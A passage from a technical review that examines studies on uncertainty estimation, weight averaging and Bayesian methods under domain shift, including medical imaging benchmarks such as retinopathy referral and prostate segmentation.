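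When the relationship between images and labels changes, most of the error comes from bias, which is why weight averaging fails on Colored MNIST. Under covariate shift, variance grows as the target images become less like the training images, so averaging can remove more error. This growth in variance is derived under the paper's assumptions about very wide networks.

The same theory attributes a second part of the effect of covariate shift to bias, which is the error on target images of a kind that never occurs in the source data. An example is sketches for a network trained on photographs. Averaging can't remove this error, but Ramé and colleagues suggest that pretraining can reduce it by mapping the source and target images to similar features.

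They also doubt that flatness explains the success of weight averaging, because sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat solutions directly, does worse on unseen domains. *SWAD* weakens this objection, since it measured flatter solutions for weight averaging than for SAM. A better argument is that adding SAM to weight averaging helps on familiar data but not on unseen domains.

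### What the averaging results imply for Bayesian methods

Ramé and colleagues report that averaging weights along a single training run already gave the best DomainBed results in 2022, and that their own method, DiWA, improved on it on all the real-world datasets. They also report that methods that try to learn features common to all domains had at best improved slightly on empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Although they were evaluating their own method, they used the shared test suite. By their account, methods with no uncertainty estimate led a benchmark on which papers on Bayesian methods also report gains.

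Several Bayesian methods include weight averaging. SWAG centres its Gaussian on the average of the stored weights, so its 2.5-point gain on iWildCam could come from that average rather than from sampling around it. Testing the average alone would settle this, but Seligmann and colleagues don't report such a test. The only close comparison described so far comes from Shen and colleagues, whose Posterior Generalization method keeps most of its gain when it averages weights across domains without a posterior.

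The ensemble results support combining diverse, well-trained networks, which doesn't require a correct posterior or a separate estimate of each kind of uncertainty. They could also be read as evidence for Bayesian averaging, since Bayesian prediction averages over models and Seligmann and colleagues treat a deep ensemble as a rough approximation to the posterior. However, the methods closest to the posterior on corrupted CIFAR-10 weren't the most accurate.

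### Large pretrained models

The vision networks in these comparisons are small by current standards and were pretrained on ImageNet. Image–text models are trained on far larger datasets, so the comparisons don't establish whether Bayesian fine-tuning still changes accuracy in those models.

The closest evidence comes from the two text datasets in Seligmann and colleagues' study, where, unlike on the image datasets, ensembles brought almost no benefit. On reviews by new reviewers, accuracy was 65.5% for one DistilBERT model and 65.9% for the ensemble. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all the members start near the same pretrained weights and end up at nearly the same solution. The covariance in the error formula would then almost equal the variance. But the image networks also started from shared pretrained weights and their ensembles did help, so shared pretraining can't be the whole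 explanation.

Bayes by Backprop did little for accuracy on images, but it raised accuracy on the same reviews to 69.5%. It raised accuracy for familiar reviewers even more, from 67.8% to 73.0%, so the benefit wasn't specific to shift. Its calibration error more than doubled, from 6.7 to 15.4 points. On toxic comments, accuracy for the worst group rose from 42.0% to 53.7%, while the average over all groups rose only from 91.6% to 91.8%. A change in the cut-off between the two classes could produce this pattern. Neither reducing the ordinary network's weight penalty nor applying dropout and SWAG to the last layers only matched Bayes by Backprop. The researchers caution that the ensembles' failure might be specific to DistilBERT.

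More recent work on large multimodal models often leaves the weights unchanged. Zhou and colleagues place a few labelled examples in the model's input, choosing them so that images of the same class match across domains. They describe this choice as supplying a useful Bayesian prior, but they don't use a distribution over weights. With seven examples, they report improvements of 34.2% on Camelyon17 and 16.9% on HAM10000, another medical dataset, over the same model without examples. That baseline had no labelled images to learn from, so the gains can't be compared with gains over ERM.

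A direct test would compare four ways of fine-tuning the same image–text model, each with the same tuning budget: ordinary fine-tuning, a Bayesian last layer, an ensemble and weight averaging. The target images would also have to be of a kind absent from the pretraining data, which is hard to verify when that data comes from billions of web pages.

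## Tests of whether the estimates are separate

To test whether aleatoric, epistemic and domain estimates are separate, a researcher has to vary one source of uncertainty at a time and check that only the matching estimate changes. Relabelling some training images at random adds aleatoric uncertainty, removing training images adds epistemic uncertainty, and testing on sketches instead of photographs adds domain uncertainty.

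Changing one kind of uncertainty in these ways can also change the other, depending on the measure. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p. After n tosses, the estimate of p has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. With 100 tosses, that is 0.0025 for a fair coin but only about 0.0005 for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. If variance is the measure, noisier labels therefore raise epistemic uncertainty too, but the mutual information is about 0.007 bits for both coins. A researcher has to choose the measure first and then work out how a perfect estimate would respond to each change.

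Many studies instead compute the correlation between two estimates over a set of images. A rank correlation of 1 means both estimates put the images in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. A very high correlation is a bad sign, because the two estimates carry nearly the same information. But some correlation may come from the images themselves, for example if the rarest kinds of image are also the most ambiguous. A low correlation does little to show that either estimate measures what it should, since two sets of random numbers would also have a low correlation.

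### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) write in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that earlier work on disentanglement relied mostly on theory or on plots of a few examples, such as those in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, 2022). Their own study tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks. They started with pretrained ResNet-50 networks and trained them on ImageNet for 50 epochs, leaving out one method that was too unstable at that scale. They then repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 with all nineteen methods. They searched for good settings for each method before running it with five random seeds.

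The entropy split applies to the twelve methods that output a distribution over class probabilities, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and two evidential networks. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A different split, based on a generalised bias–variance formula, gave similar results. Artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the dataset did not lower the correlations much.

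The way networks disagree could explain part of this. Suppose two networks always differ by one unit in the log-odds of a class, log(p/(1 − p)). For a borderline image, they might give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, which makes the aleatoric part 0.96 bits and the epistemic part 0.044 bits. For a clear image, they might give 0.994 and 0.984, which makes the parts 0.087 and 0.002 bits. Both parts fall even though the networks differ by the same amount in log-odds. Ideal estimates wouldn't behave this way. After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.20 for the fair coin and 0.46 for the biased coin, and this extra spread keeps the mutual information constant. The networks in an ensemble would likewise have to disagree more in log-odds about images on which the ensemble is confident, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that.

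Mucsányi and colleagues also considered whether the correlation might come from ImageNet itself. Ambiguous images are rarer in its training set than clear ones, so even perfect aleatoric and epistemic estimates would correlate somewhat. To measure this effect, they compared disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates from the bias–variance split, and found correlations of at most 0.45. This figure may be too low, because noise in either quantity weakens the correlation, but it is well below 0.78.

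Two estimates with a rank correlation of only 0.15 give better evidence that separation is possible on ImageNet. The first is the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions. The second comes from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

### Which method did best at which task

Mucsányi and colleagues then tested every method on practical tasks, using whichever of up to fourteen summary scores worked best for it. The table gives the main results on ImageNet.

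| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling corrupted images from clean ones | Mahalanobis was best; a related density method, DDU, was worst, with an area under the ROC curve of 67.5% |
| Ranking images by annotator disagreement | Almost all methods had correlations of 0.37 to 0.46, with no clear winner |
| Telling the model's errors from its correct answers | The two evidential networks were best; most others were within 1.4 points of an ordinary network |
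| Refusing to label the most uncertain images | Nearly all methods scored similarly, and few beat an ordinary network |
| Calibration | The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling were much better than an ordinary network |

The scores that theory recommends often did not perform best. A shallow ensemble, which has one shared backbone and several output layers, was the best of the twelve distributional methods at detecting corruption. But when Mucsányi and colleagues used the parts of the entropy split instead of the scores that worked best for the ensemble, it performed only as well as an ordinary network.

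The Mahalanobis result is less useful for domain generalisation than it looks. The method learns how to weight the network's layers from a validation set that contains corrupted images, and in this experiment those images had the same corruptions at the same severity as the test images. The method's lead disappeared when it was tested at the next severity level. A developer who has never seen the target domain can't supply validation images that match it this closely.

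The corruption task is also an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty, because corruption both adds noise and changes the domain. Shrinking the training set would be a more direct test. De Jong and co-authors did this in a follow-up study, and Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of it on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to ImageNet in other respects. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the methods' rankings on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less. On ImageNet, uncertainty scores still picked out errors about as well when heavy corruption had reduced accuracy to below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they got worse as accuracy fell. Much of the literature on separate estimates uses small images, so its conclusions may not carry over to larger ones.

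### Near-zero correlation in object detection

Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, report a correlation of 0.048 between their two estimates across 21,324 pedestrian detections in video from the MOT17 dataset. This seems to contradict the ImageNet results, but the experiments differ in almost every respect, including the task and the definitions of the estimates.

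Kumar and colleagues compute both estimates from the features of a fixed network, not from the entropy split. The aleatoric estimate is the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and the average features of all the calibration images. The epistemic estimate is a weighted sum of three scores. The first rises when an image has few close neighbours in feature space, the second when the neighbours vary in only a few directions, and the third when the image's features change a lot from layer to layer.

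The weights are chosen partly to reduce the correlation between the weighted sum of the scores and the aleatoric estimate. This makes a low correlation easy to obtain, whatever the scores measure. For example, if one score has a covariance of 0.3 with the aleatoric estimate and another has −0.1, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 make the covariance of the sum zero. In the ablation, the average absolute correlation over 24 combinations of detector and dataset was 0.23 with equal weights, 0.11 with weights fixed for each dataset and 0.047 with weights optimised for each combination.

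The reported range is also inconsistent. The text gives absolute correlations between 0.011 and 0.082, but the main results table lists values up to 0.197. Even 0.197 is far below 0.78, so the two scores differ, but this doesn't show that one measures aleatoric uncertainty and the other epistemic uncertainty.

The clearest problem is with the Mahalanobis distance, which Kumar and colleagues use to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, reasoning that blur and occlusion push features away from the average. In the ImageNet study, a more elaborate version of this distance was the best detector of corrupted images but had no correlation with annotator disagreement, so Mucsányi and colleagues treat it as purely epistemic. The features of a pedestrian in an unusual pose could also be far from the average, even if the pedestrian isn't blurred or hidden.

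To validate the aleatoric estimate, Kumar and colleagues show that it rises as the predicted box overlaps less with the true one (a correlation of 0.48 on one video). This shows that it tracks errors, but a good epistemic estimate should too. For the epistemic estimate, they show that the average falls from 0.57 for the smallest version of a detector to 0.24 for the largest. But this estimate is a weighted sum of scores, and the weights also change with the detector. The score for differences between layers has a weight of 0.78 in the smallest version and 0.34 in the largest, so the two averages don't measure the same quantity.

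The pair of estimates was nonetheless useful. A controller that used both to decide when to switch to a larger detector saved 58.2% of the computation needed to run the largest detector throughout, with almost no loss of quality. A version that used only the total uncertainty saved 44.6%. This is good evidence that the two scores contain different information, but a controller can benefit from that even if neither score measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

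### Checking each estimate against its own source

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) compare each estimate with a reference from outside the model. They use FERPlus, a dataset in which ten people labelled the emotion in each photograph of a face. The reference for aleatoric uncertainty is how much the ten people disagree. The reference for epistemic uncertainty is whether an image is from the original test set or has been corrupted, although in this report's terms corruption is a change of domain.

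One test applied the entropy split to an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. Each part of the split did better than the other on the task it was meant for, but only slightly. The aleatoric part had a rank correlation of 0.657 with annotator disagreement, compared with 0.586 for the epistemic part. In detecting corrupted images, the epistemic part had an average area under the ROC curve of 59.9%, compared with 58.7% for the aleatoric part, where guessing gives 50%. The epistemic part therefore tracked human disagreement much better than it detected corrupted images.

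Inoshita and Ueno call this "conditional separation" and propose a system that uses it to reject images with high epistemic uncertainty and pass on the remaining ambiguous faces, labelled as ambiguous. When the threshold was set to reject 70% of corrupted images, the system kept 18.0% of the ambiguous but familiar faces, compared with 9.8% when an ordinary network's confidence was used instead. They present this as a 1.8-fold advantage, but rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The epistemic estimate rejected ambiguous familiar faces more often (82%) than corrupted images (70%), the opposite of what was intended.

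The epistemic estimate responded even more weakly to a real change of domain. It scored 53.8%, close to chance, on RAF-DB, another collection of faces. Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable because the two collections look similar in greyscale. But accuracy fell from 86% on the original collection to about 71% on RAF-DB. Differences in how people labelled the two collections may explain part of that drop, but a user would still want a warning. The estimate did better on 176 images without a face, scoring 75.4%.

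*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) adds a small module to a trained network to produce both estimates. The module learns a variance for the aleatoric estimate. For the epistemic estimate, it changes the network's internal features as much as it can while trying to keep the prediction the same, then measures how much the prediction changed. On the medical dataset GLV2, the aleatoric estimate was better at flagging misclassified images (87.0% against 76.9%). On HAM10000, another medical dataset, the epistemic estimate was better (85.5% against 76.9%). Xu and Fan suggest that a different source of uncertainty dominates in each dataset. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because nobody measured the true sources.

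### Total entropy and density on new domains

Other recent studies measure how uncertainty changes across domains without separating its sources. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) sample predictions by randomly skipping whole blocks of layers at test time, much as Monte Carlo dropout switches off single units. They trained three object detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on six new domains in COCO-O, a companion dataset. The table compares ordinary photographs with tattoos, the domain with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy here is mean average precision, a standard detection score between 0 and 1.

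| Detector | Accuracy: photographs | Tattoos | Entropy: photographs | Tattoos | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.266 | 0.054 | 0.646 | 1.375 | 113% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.491 | 0.148 | 0.0091 | 0.0110 | 21% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.437 | 0.135 | 0.0916 | 0.1218 | 33% |

All three detectors lose more than two thirds of their accuracy, but only Faster R-CNN's entropy rises sharply. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign that the other two are overconfident. The entropies aren't directly comparable, though. Faster R-CNN outputs class probabilities that sum to one, and its entropy is the standard entropy of that distribution. The other two detectors give each class a separate yes-or-no probability, and Müller and colleagues average the entropies over all classes. Most classes are obviously absent from any given box, so their entropies are low, and including them in the average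 can hide a large change in the few plausible classes.

Entropy also ranked some domains in the wrong order. Faster R-CNN and RT-DETRx were less accurate on sketches than on handmade objects, yet their entropy was lower on sketches. One possible reason is that a detector outputs only boxes above a confidence threshold, so an object it misses adds nothing to the average entropy, even if the new domain caused the miss.

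Müller and colleagues describe their method as estimating epistemic uncertainty, but they report only total entropy, averaged over each domain's detections, so the results can't show which part of the entropy rose.

*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a separate domain term for image–text models. Its method, DDA-UQ, works with CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. DDA-UQ fits one Gaussian per class to CLIP's image features and computes two numbers for each image. The first, the negative log-density under all the Gaussians together, measures domain uncertainty. The second is the entropy of the class probabilities that the Gaussians imply, which the researchers call aleatoric.

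A small network then combines the two numbers with the image features into a score for how likely CLIP is to be wrong. The area under the ROC curve for this score was 92.4% on ImageNet, 90.5% on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and 86.3% on corrupted ImageNet images. ViLU, an earlier method that learns to predict CLIP's errors from labelled examples, reached 89.5%, 78.2% and 73.4%.

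These results support modelling the density of features, but they provide little evidence that the estimates are separate. On another dataset, Caltech101, adding both estimates to the image features raised the score from 88.1% to 92.8%, but the ablation doesn't test either one alone. DDA-UQ also updates its Gaussians with unlabelled test images, which strict domain generalisation forbids. When the researchers let ViLU adapt to test images too, its score on ImageNet-R rose to 84.1%, so adaptation accounts for part of the difference.

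The experiment also shows why domain estimates and error estimates should be kept separate. CLIP was more accurate on ImageNet-R (74.3%) than on ImageNet (66.7%). A perfect domain estimate could be high for every cartoon in ImageNet-R, and CLIP could still label most of them correctly.

### Whether evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty

Evidential networks are designed to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately in a single pass through one network. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and co-authors question whether they do. A central objection is that the evidence a network learns need not depend on how much data it was trained on.

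This follows from the training objective. A common version minimises, for each image x with label y,

E_μ[−log μ_y] + λ KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

where μ is a vector of class probabilities drawn from the network's Dirichlet output Dir(α). The first term rewards probability on the correct label, and the second pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet. If the true class probabilities are p(k|x), and the network is flexible and has unlimited data, the best output is

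αₖ = 1 + p(k|x)/λ

The total evidence is therefore 1/λ for every image of a familiar kind. With seven classes and λ = 0.1, it is 10, and the reported uncertainty is 7/17, or 0.41. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but this number stays at 0.41 however many images are added. Setting λ to 0.01 lowers it to 0.07 with no new data. The formula doesn't cover the original evidential network, which penalises only evidence for the wrong classes.

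The formula also helps explain the high correlations on ImageNet. If the total evidence is the same for every image, the aleatoric and epistemic parts both depend only on the class probabilities, so they can't vary independently. The objective also doesn't constrain the output for images unlike the training data, so whether a sketch gets little evidence depends on how the network extrapolates.

One defence is that many uses need only a ranking. A hospital that passes the most uncertain tenth of its scans to a doctor needs the errors to rank highest, whatever the exact uncertainty values are. The two evidential networks in the ImageNet study ranked errors best, but they were also less accurate, and Mucsányi and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared among networks of similar accuracy. The ranking is also unreliable across datasets. On GLV2, Xu and Fan measured 55.9% for the epistemic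 estimate of PostNet, one of the two evidential methods, and 82.9% for a Bayesian network.

A developer can also restore the missing source by training several evidential networks and measuring how much they disagree. This would make the epistemic estimate depend on the training data again, but the method would lose its main advantage of needing only one network.

### A test of all three uncertainties

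No study described so far varies label noise, training-set size and domain in one experiment and then checks all three estimates on held-out domains. DomainNet would suit this test because it has six domains and enough images to still train a model after removing most of them. The table shows how ideal estimates would respond to each change, with mutual information as the epistemic measure and the domain estimate computed per image.

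| Change | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More label noise | rises | stays about the same | stays the same |
| Fewer images from every source domain | stays the same | rises | stays about the same |
| Unseen domain, equally clear images | stays the same | may rise | rises |

A researcher could add a known amount of aleatoric uncertainty by relabelling 0%, 20% or 40% of the dogs as horses in every source domain. The correct entropy for a clear picture of a dog, whether a sketch or a photograph, is then 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. The aleatoric estimate on the unseen domain can be compared with this value, which annotator disagreement can only approximate.

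A researcher could test the epistemic estimate by training separate models on 10%, 30% and 100% of the source images. They could test the domain estimate by comparing new images from the source domains with images from the held-out domain. Sketches may be harder to recognise than photographs, so several people should label the test images first. The researcher can then compare only images on which people agree equally often.

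The table uses "may rise" because researchers disagree about whether domain uncertainty is part of epistemic uncertainty. A test can still distinguish the two estimates by varying both the domain and the training-set size. If the source domains include photographs and sketches are held out, adding source images should steadily reduce epistemic uncertainty about new photographs. The domain estimate should remain high for sketches if it measures something different. If both estimates fall at the same rate on sketches, the domain estimate adds no information beyond the epistemic estimate.

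Each response could be scored as the chance that an image gets a higher estimate after the change than before it. A good set of estimates would score well above 50% for the matching changes and close to 50% where the table shows no expected response. A random number used as an estimate would fail the first requirement because it would score about 50% for every change, although it would pass a test based only on low correlation between estimates. Total entropy would fail the second requirement because it would also respond to changes where no response is expected.

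Three noise levels, three training-set sizes and six held-out domains give 54 settings, which would require 270 networks with an ensemble of five in each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained far more for DomainBed. All choices, including any weights in the estimates, would have to be based on source images alone. Otherwise a method could do well because it had already used examples of the shifts it was supposed to detect, as the Mahalanobis distance had with corruptions on ImageNet.

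## Studies on medical images from new hospitals

A new hospital is a harder test than a new drawing style because the scanner, the patients and how doctors label the images can all differ from the training data at once. This makes the results more relevant to practice but harder to explain, since comparing two hospitals can't show which change caused the errors.

Uncertainty estimates can also be useful in medicine without raising accuracy, because a hospital can refer the most uncertain cases to a doctor. A study may therefore find that they improve accuracy at the new hospital, calibration, or only the choice of cases to refer.

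### Referring uncertain eye scans

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) introduced the RETINA Benchmark, a detailed referral test for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It extended *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019), which compared fewer methods on a network about a tenth of the size.

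Medical experts graded each photograph of a retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The networks had to decide whether the grade was at least 2, the point at which international guidelines recommend seeing an eye specialist. In the country shift, the networks trained on 35,126 photographs from the United States and were tested on 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs were noisier and came from different patients and cameras. In the severity shift, the networks trained only on photographs with grades 0 to 2 and were tested on 3,524 with grades 3 and 4.

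For the referral test, the researchers ranked the images by total entropy, removed the most uncertain ones and measured performance on the rest. The table shows results for the country shift in per cent, with three networks in each ensemble. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies before and after referral. For example, the single ordinary network mislabelled 13.8% of all Indian images and 12.4% of the half kept after referral, so the kept half contained 45% of the errors and the referred half 55%.

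| Method | Accuracy: US | India | Errors in the referred half: US | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 88.6 | 86.2 | 82 | 55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 86.8 | 86 | 55 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7 | 84.1 | 81 | 75 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 87.5 | 86 | 70 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8 | 87.0 | 81 | 76 |
| Ensemble of Rank-1 networks | 89.3 | 88.3 | 86 | 72 |

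In India, the ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout did little better than chance, since referring half the images at random would catch 50% of the errors. The ensemble of mean-field networks caught 76%. If doctors labelled every referred image correctly, the overall error rate would be 3.2% with this ensemble and 6.2% with the ordinary network. Without referral, their accuracies differ by only 0.8 points, so nearly all of the benefit comes from which images are referred. On American data alone, dropout would have looked better than the ensemble, because it was both more accurate and better at referral there.

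Some Bayesian methods did raise accuracy in India. The best result, 88.9%, came from an ensemble trained with a form of variational inference that puts the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. This was 2.7 points above the ordinary network and 1.4 above the deep ensemble.

The researchers also used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the predicted probability of disease separates diseased eyes from healthy ones. For the ordinary network in India, the area fell from 92.2% without referral to 55.4% after the most uncertain 70% of images were referred, while accuracy barely changed (86.2% and 85.4%). A network that is confident mainly when it predicts "healthy" could produce this pattern. If 150 of 1,000 remaining eyes were diseased and the network confidently called all 1,000 healthy, its accuracy would be 85% but the area under the curve would be about 50%. Confidently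 calling a diseased eye healthy is the most dangerous error because no doctor would see the image. The ensemble of mean-field networks still had an area under the curve of 94.2% after the same referral.

Entropy was also not useful for detecting that the images came from a new country. When used to distinguish Indian images from American ones, it scored 37.6% for the ordinary network and 52.4% for the best method, barely above chance. Most methods scored below chance, which means they tended to be more certain about the Indian images.

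In the severity shift, every test image shows disease, so accuracy is the share of diseased eyes detected. Monte Carlo dropout detected 86.4%, the ordinary network 74.4% and the deep ensemble 74.5%, while the other single Bayesian networks detected between 52.0% and 71.5%. After half the images were referred, dropout reached 99.5% and the ordinary network 93.2%. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* attributes dropout's lead to its epistemic uncertainty, but the study ranked images by total entropy, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty. Dropout also regularises training, and it already outperformed the ordinary network on the severity grades seen in training.

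The severity shift also shows why high uncertainty on unfamiliar images isn't always desirable. An ensemble trained with a variant of mean-field inference was the best at flagging severe cases as unfamiliar (79.7%) but detected only 54.4% of them. Dropout scored 34.9% at flagging them because its uncertainty tended to be lower on severe cases than on familiar ones, which is reasonable if advanced disease is easier to see.

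All these results use settings chosen on American images. When the researchers also used a separate set of 733 Indian images to choose settings, accuracy and referral in India both improved. This is no longer domain generalisation, but a hospital that can label a few hundred of its own images may prefer it.

### Fixed features with a simple probabilistic model

Medical datasets are often small, and a network that learns its features from one hospital can overfit them to that hospital's images. Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Scattering*, avoid learning features at all. They filter the image with wavelets, which are small fixed wave patterns at several scales and orientations, take absolute values, and repeat this once. For two wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂, one feature is the average over the image of

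| |image ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ |

where ∗ means convolution. Adding noise ε to an image changes its features by at most a constant times the size of ε, and small distortions have similarly limited effects. This doesn't guarantee good predictions at a new hospital, where changes in staining or lighting may be large.

A Gaussian process then predicts a number from the features. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which images with similar features tend to have similar outputs. In its standard form, the variance of the prediction for features x is

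k(x,x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k + σ²

Here k(x,x) is the variance before training, k contains the similarities between x and the training images, K contains those among the training images, and σ² is the noise in the labels. The first two terms together are the epistemic part, which is largest when an image resembles none of the training images. The aleatoric part, σ², is the same for every image, so an image on which doctors would disagree gets no extra uncertainty.

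In both medical tests, the model predicts a pixel count rather than a diagnosis. The first test uses the number of pixels covered by cell nuclei in a tissue image, with training and test images from different institutions. The second uses the number of lesion pixels in a skin image, with training images from Austria and test images from Australia. The table gives results for the tissue images, averaged over five random draws of 1,000 training and 250 test images. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt are pretrained vision models whose features are the inputs to the same kind of Gaussian process. Lower values are better in both columns.

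| Method | Typical error (pixels) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 635 | 1.33 |
| Ensemble of five small networks | 475 | 11.00 |
| ConvNeXt, smallest version | 490 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 447 | 0.84 |
| Scattering | 392 | 0.82 |

Scattering had the smallest error, but its standard deviation over the five draws was 46 pixels, so its lead over DINOv2 is uncertain. With all 10,808 training images and an approximate Gaussian process, the error was 375 pixels for scattering and 392 for DINOv2, but DINOv2 had better likelihood and calibration. On the skin images, the error was 540 pixels for scattering and 515 for the smallest ConvNeXt, a difference that was again within the variation between runs.

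Fichera and colleagues write that all the methods with fixed features beat the ensemble on every metric, but the table shows that this is not true of ConvNeXt's error on tissue images. The ensemble's main weakness was overconfidence. On the skin images, its errors were 23% smaller than those of the constant prediction, but its prediction intervals were 83% narrower.

Calibration alone is again not enough to judge the uncertainty estimates. On the full skin dataset, the share of true values inside the intervals missed its target by 8 percentage points for scattering and 3 for the constant prediction. On the full tissue dataset, scattering was well calibrated, but its interval widths averaged 2.56, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 between images, so they would give a doctor almost no help in choosing which counts to check. The study includes no referral test.

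The comparison may also favour scattering, because the researchers report each method's best configuration and scattering has more settings to vary. On the skin images, changing only the largest wavelet scale raised the error from 543 to 584 pixels. The fit to the training data did not reliably indicate the best setting, so a developer without Australian images could easily have chosen the worse one. Fichera and colleagues present the method as a baseline for judging complex methods, and the evidence supports this more modest use.

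### Outlining the prostate

Segmentation studies usually measure accuracy with the Dice score. If A is the predicted region and B the region a doctor drew, the score is

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

It is 100% for identical regions and 0% for regions that don't overlap.

*DeepBayesFlow* (Fang, 2026) applies a Bayesian method to magnetic resonance images of the prostate. It builds on BayeSeg (Gao et al., 2023), a method for modelling what stays the same between domains. DeepBayesFlow treats an image as the sum of shape, appearance and noise, assigns probability distributions to shape and appearance, and draws the outline from shape alone. This should help if a new scanner mainly changes the appearance.

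Fang adds three components. The main one is a normalising flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns a Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, such as one with two peaks. The others are a variational objective that allows such distributions and a new way of sampling from them. These distributions describe hidden features of the image, not the network's weights. The flow operates only during training, and the final prediction doesn't average over posterior samples, so any gain in accuracy comes from better training and not from Bayesian model averaging.

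The table gives Dice scores in per cent after training at one hospital, RUNMC, and testing at three others.

| Method | BMC | BIDMC | HK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.7 | 17.7 | 68.5 | 53.3 |
| DSU | 78.7 | 31.0 | 73.9 | 61.2 |
| BayeSeg | 77.7 | 63.2 | 82.6 | 74.5 |
| DeepBayesFlow | 81.1 | 74.7 | 83.7 | 79.8 |

BayeSeg accounts for 21.2 of the 26.5 points that DeepBayesFlow gains over ERM. About 70% of the remaining 5.3 points come from one hospital, BIDMC. In the ablation, the version without the three new components has exactly BayeSeg's scores, and versions with two of the three average between 77.3% and 78.3%. Fang used a single random seed, so chance could explain the differences between these versions. The experiments use two public collections with only 110 labelled scans in total.

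In a second experiment, with training at BMC, the reported averages are 63.7% for DeepBayesFlow and 56.6% for BayeSeg, but the baseline figures look unreliable. All six earlier methods score exactly 1.1 points lower at the training hospital than in the first experiment. Their scores at RUNMC, which is now held out, are also exactly 4.5 points lower than their scores at BMC when it was held out in the first experiment. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such constant differences, so this experiment needs to be repeated independently before it can count as support.

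Fang describes the uncertainty estimates as well calibrated but measures neither calibration nor referral. The evidence is limited to Dice scores and mainly concerns one difficult hospital.

### Matching images to written descriptions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DistMedVL*, outline lesions with the help of a short text about each image. They keep a pretrained image–text model fixed and train small added modules and the part that draws the outline. The modules represent each piece of text as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in each of D dimensions, and measure its distance from a patch of the image with features z as

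(1/√D) Σ_d (z_d − μ_d)² / σ_d²

A difference of 1 adds 4 to the sum when the variance is 0.25, but only 0.25 when the variance is 4. So dimensions with a high variance count less in the matching.

The variance σ² is supposed to represent both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but training rewards only accurate outlines and correct matches between images and texts. Unlike Kendall and Gal's loss, this objective doesn't tie σ² to the size of any error, so σ² may be a useful learned weighting without measuring uncertainty.

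The method was tested on three datasets it hadn't trained on. The table gives Dice scores in per cent, and the gains are in points over the best competing method.

| Images | DistMedVL, unseen set | Best competitor | Gain, unseen set | Gain, familiar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 83.43 | 82.66 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| Colonoscopy | 84.64 | 83.60 | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| Thyroid ultrasound | 68.02 | 65.64 | 2.38 | 1.86 |

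The gain of 0.77 points on the unseen breast set is weak evidence, because the set has 232 images and Li, Xu and colleagues don't report the variation between runs. The gain on familiar breast images was larger, which suggests that the method improves segmentation in general rather than being especially good at handling a new source.

The thyroid gain is larger but has a more serious problem, because a language model wrote the descriptions of the thyroid images, including those in the unseen set, using the correct outlines as a guide. The text can therefore reveal where the lesion is. When the researchers reversed the directions in the descriptions of familiar thyroid images, the Dice score fell from 84.39% to 80.83%, so the segmentation model uses these location cues. A new hospital wouldn't have the correct outlines needed to write such descriptions.

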